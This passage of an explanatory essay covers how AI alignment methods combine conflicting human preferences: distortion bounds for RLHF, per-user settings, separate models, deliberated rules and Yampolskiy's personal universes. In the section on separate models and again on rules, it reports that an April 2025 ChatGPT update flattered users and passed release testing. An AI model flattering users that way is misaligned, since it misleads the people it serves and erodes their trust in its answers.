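The proof relies on a case in which the comparisons contain no useful information. Suppose 20 per cent of users get a satisfaction of 1 from one special answer and 0 from any other, while the remaining 80 per cent get 0 from the special answer and 0.1 from any other. With β = 5, every answer, including the special one, wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The data therefore can't be used to identify the special answer, even though it would give an average satisfaction of 0.20 and any other answer would give 0.08.

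Nash learning from human feedback, a method that trains the assistant towards a maximal lottery, achieves the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee. RLHF has a weaker guarantee. With β = 5, its distortion is at most about 6.4 if the company doesn't limit how far the assistant may move from its earlier behaviour. With such a limit, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. This can happen when most comparisons involve an answer the assistant hardly ever gives, because the reward model then fits those comparisons well but scores the answers the assistant does give inaccurately.

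This worst case may be uncommon. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues find that RLHF can produce a nearly optimal assistant if people compare the kinds of answers the assistant already gives. If the answers they compare differ from the assistant's, some loss is unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the difference is extreme. Their result is a good reason not to abandon RLHF merely because users disagree.

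The average can still be high when one group is badly served. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for several overlapping groups at once. Another approach is to collect more information from each person. According to Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough under certain conditions, because answers from the same person show which preferences go together.

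### Settings for each user

Most disagreements about tone do not need a collective decision. If each of the 100 users in the earlier example could choose the style they prefer, average satisfaction would be 0.735, compared with 0.68 under the better of the two defaults. Offering this choice takes little extra computing power, because one model can follow different instructions for different people.

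OpenAI has given users more control over its assistant's style. It launched GPT-5 with four optional personalities, added presets such as Friendly and Efficient in November 2025, and in December let users adjust warmth, enthusiasm and emojis separately.

Settings do not reproduce everything people valued in an older model. Listener, one of GPT-5's first personalities, was meant to be "warm and laid-back" and was available on the day GPT-4o disappeared. Some protesters may not have noticed it, but others evidently wanted GPT-4o itself. The default also still matters for anyone who leaves the settings alone. Willison notes that many people had used GPT-4o only because it was the default.

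An assistant could ask users about their preferences when it matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed a reward model that learns a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They trained it on a mixture of comparisons, some judged by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without labelling which was which. Differences between the answers explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 and 77 per cent when they trained it on each kind of comparison separately. The lower figure for the mixture shows that the model detected the conflict between the two standards without labels.

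Personal settings work less well when other people bear the consequences. Someone might like an assistant that agrees with every angry thought they have about their spouse, but the spouse has no control over that setting. OpenAI says it will give users control only "to the extent that it is safe and feasible", so the company's limits still apply to everyone.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* also discusses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen, which shows that letting people decide private matters for themselves can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another. Suppose an assistant can write a crude story for either Dora or Emil. Dora would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it herself than have Emil read it. Emil would most like Dora to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides only about their own reading, Dora declines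 and Emil accepts, yet both would have preferred Dora to be the reader. This is a weak objection to personal settings, since few people would say that Emil's wishes about what Dora reads should count. But it shows that settings cannot always satisfy people whose preferences are about one another.

### Several models for several publics

A company, or several competing companies, could offer different models to groups with different tastes. This makes most sense when people value something that instructions cannot reproduce, as GPT-4o's admirers did. Training each model on its own users' choices would also keep a majority with mild preferences in one group from overruling a minority with strong preferences in another.

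Each model needs computing power and staff time, which remain scarce. A group of users can be too small to justify them, so when a company cuts costs, people with unusual tastes are the ones who lose a model. Access can also depend on ability to pay. After August 2025 only paying users could keep GPT-4o, although a free user might have been just as attached to it. The February 2026 retirement did not affect the API at the time, so other companies could still offer the model, but they depended on OpenAI to keep running it.

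More models also mean more safety work. OpenAI tests each update with automated evaluations, expert testers and small user trials, but these still missed the flattery in its April 2025 update. Ten models would need ten rounds of such tests. Separate models would not end disagreement either, because people who all like a warm assistant may want opposite things from it on politics or religion.

### Rules that people discuss first

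Some questions need the same answer for every user, such as whether an assistant should ever encourage someone to stop taking medication. For these, a company could ask a varied group of people to discuss the options and agree on written rules.

Discussion can show how much an answer matters to each person, which comparisons do not. A student can explain that learning about a grant decides whether they go to college, and wealthier participants may then accept a rule that gives them a few more seconds of reading. Participants can also make the rule specific, for example by requiring the assistant to mention financial aid whenever somebody asks about the cost of college. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it was exploring ways to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's defaults.

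The participants may not agree, though, and if they vote, Arrow's theorem applies to their votes. Halpern and colleagues point out that a written constitution for an AI system is itself made by combining preferences, and that someone must still use judgement when its principles conflict. Participants' time is also limited, so a small group has to speak for hundreds of millions of users.

The company also has to put the rules into practice. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery in April 2025. OpenAI released the update anyway, because it had no test for flattery in its release process and trusted the favourable user trial.

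### A separate world for each person

The most radical proposal is to stop combining preferences. In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) divides the problem of aligning AI with human values into three parts: learning what each person wants, combining those wishes, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first part and proposes avoiding the second by having a superintelligent AI give each person a simulated world that adapts to their wishes and is realistic enough to pass for the real one.

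At its best, the proposal gives people more than any compromise could. A person who wants adventure and a person who wants quiet would each get that in full, and could undo decisions they regretted. People could visit other worlds or share one on terms everyone accepted, and they could leave. Even someone who wanted to rule as a tyrant could do so without harming another real person.

Computing power would still be limited. Yampolskiy cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of simulated worlds, but humanity has far less energy than that now. The AI running the physical world would have to divide the available computing power, so two people who each wanted the largest and most detailed world possible would be competing for it. Every world would also depend on whoever controlled the physical machines, and Yampolskiy names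 the security of the physical world as an unsolved problem.

The proposal also fails for wishes about other people. Yampolskiy concedes that some people may want to stop others from living as they choose, and claims only that the arrangement is better for everyone who does not want others to be worse off. But many ordinary wishes involve other people too. If one parent wants to raise their child in the city and the other in the country, separate worlds could give each a simulated child, but at most one parent could live with the real one. Yampolskiy suggests making people forget they are in a simulation, which would hide the loss from a parent who wanted to raise the real child.

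Yampolskiy imagines that the simulated inhabitants would not be conscious. If they were, the tyrant's subjects would be real victims, and the AI would again have to weigh one being's wishes against another's.
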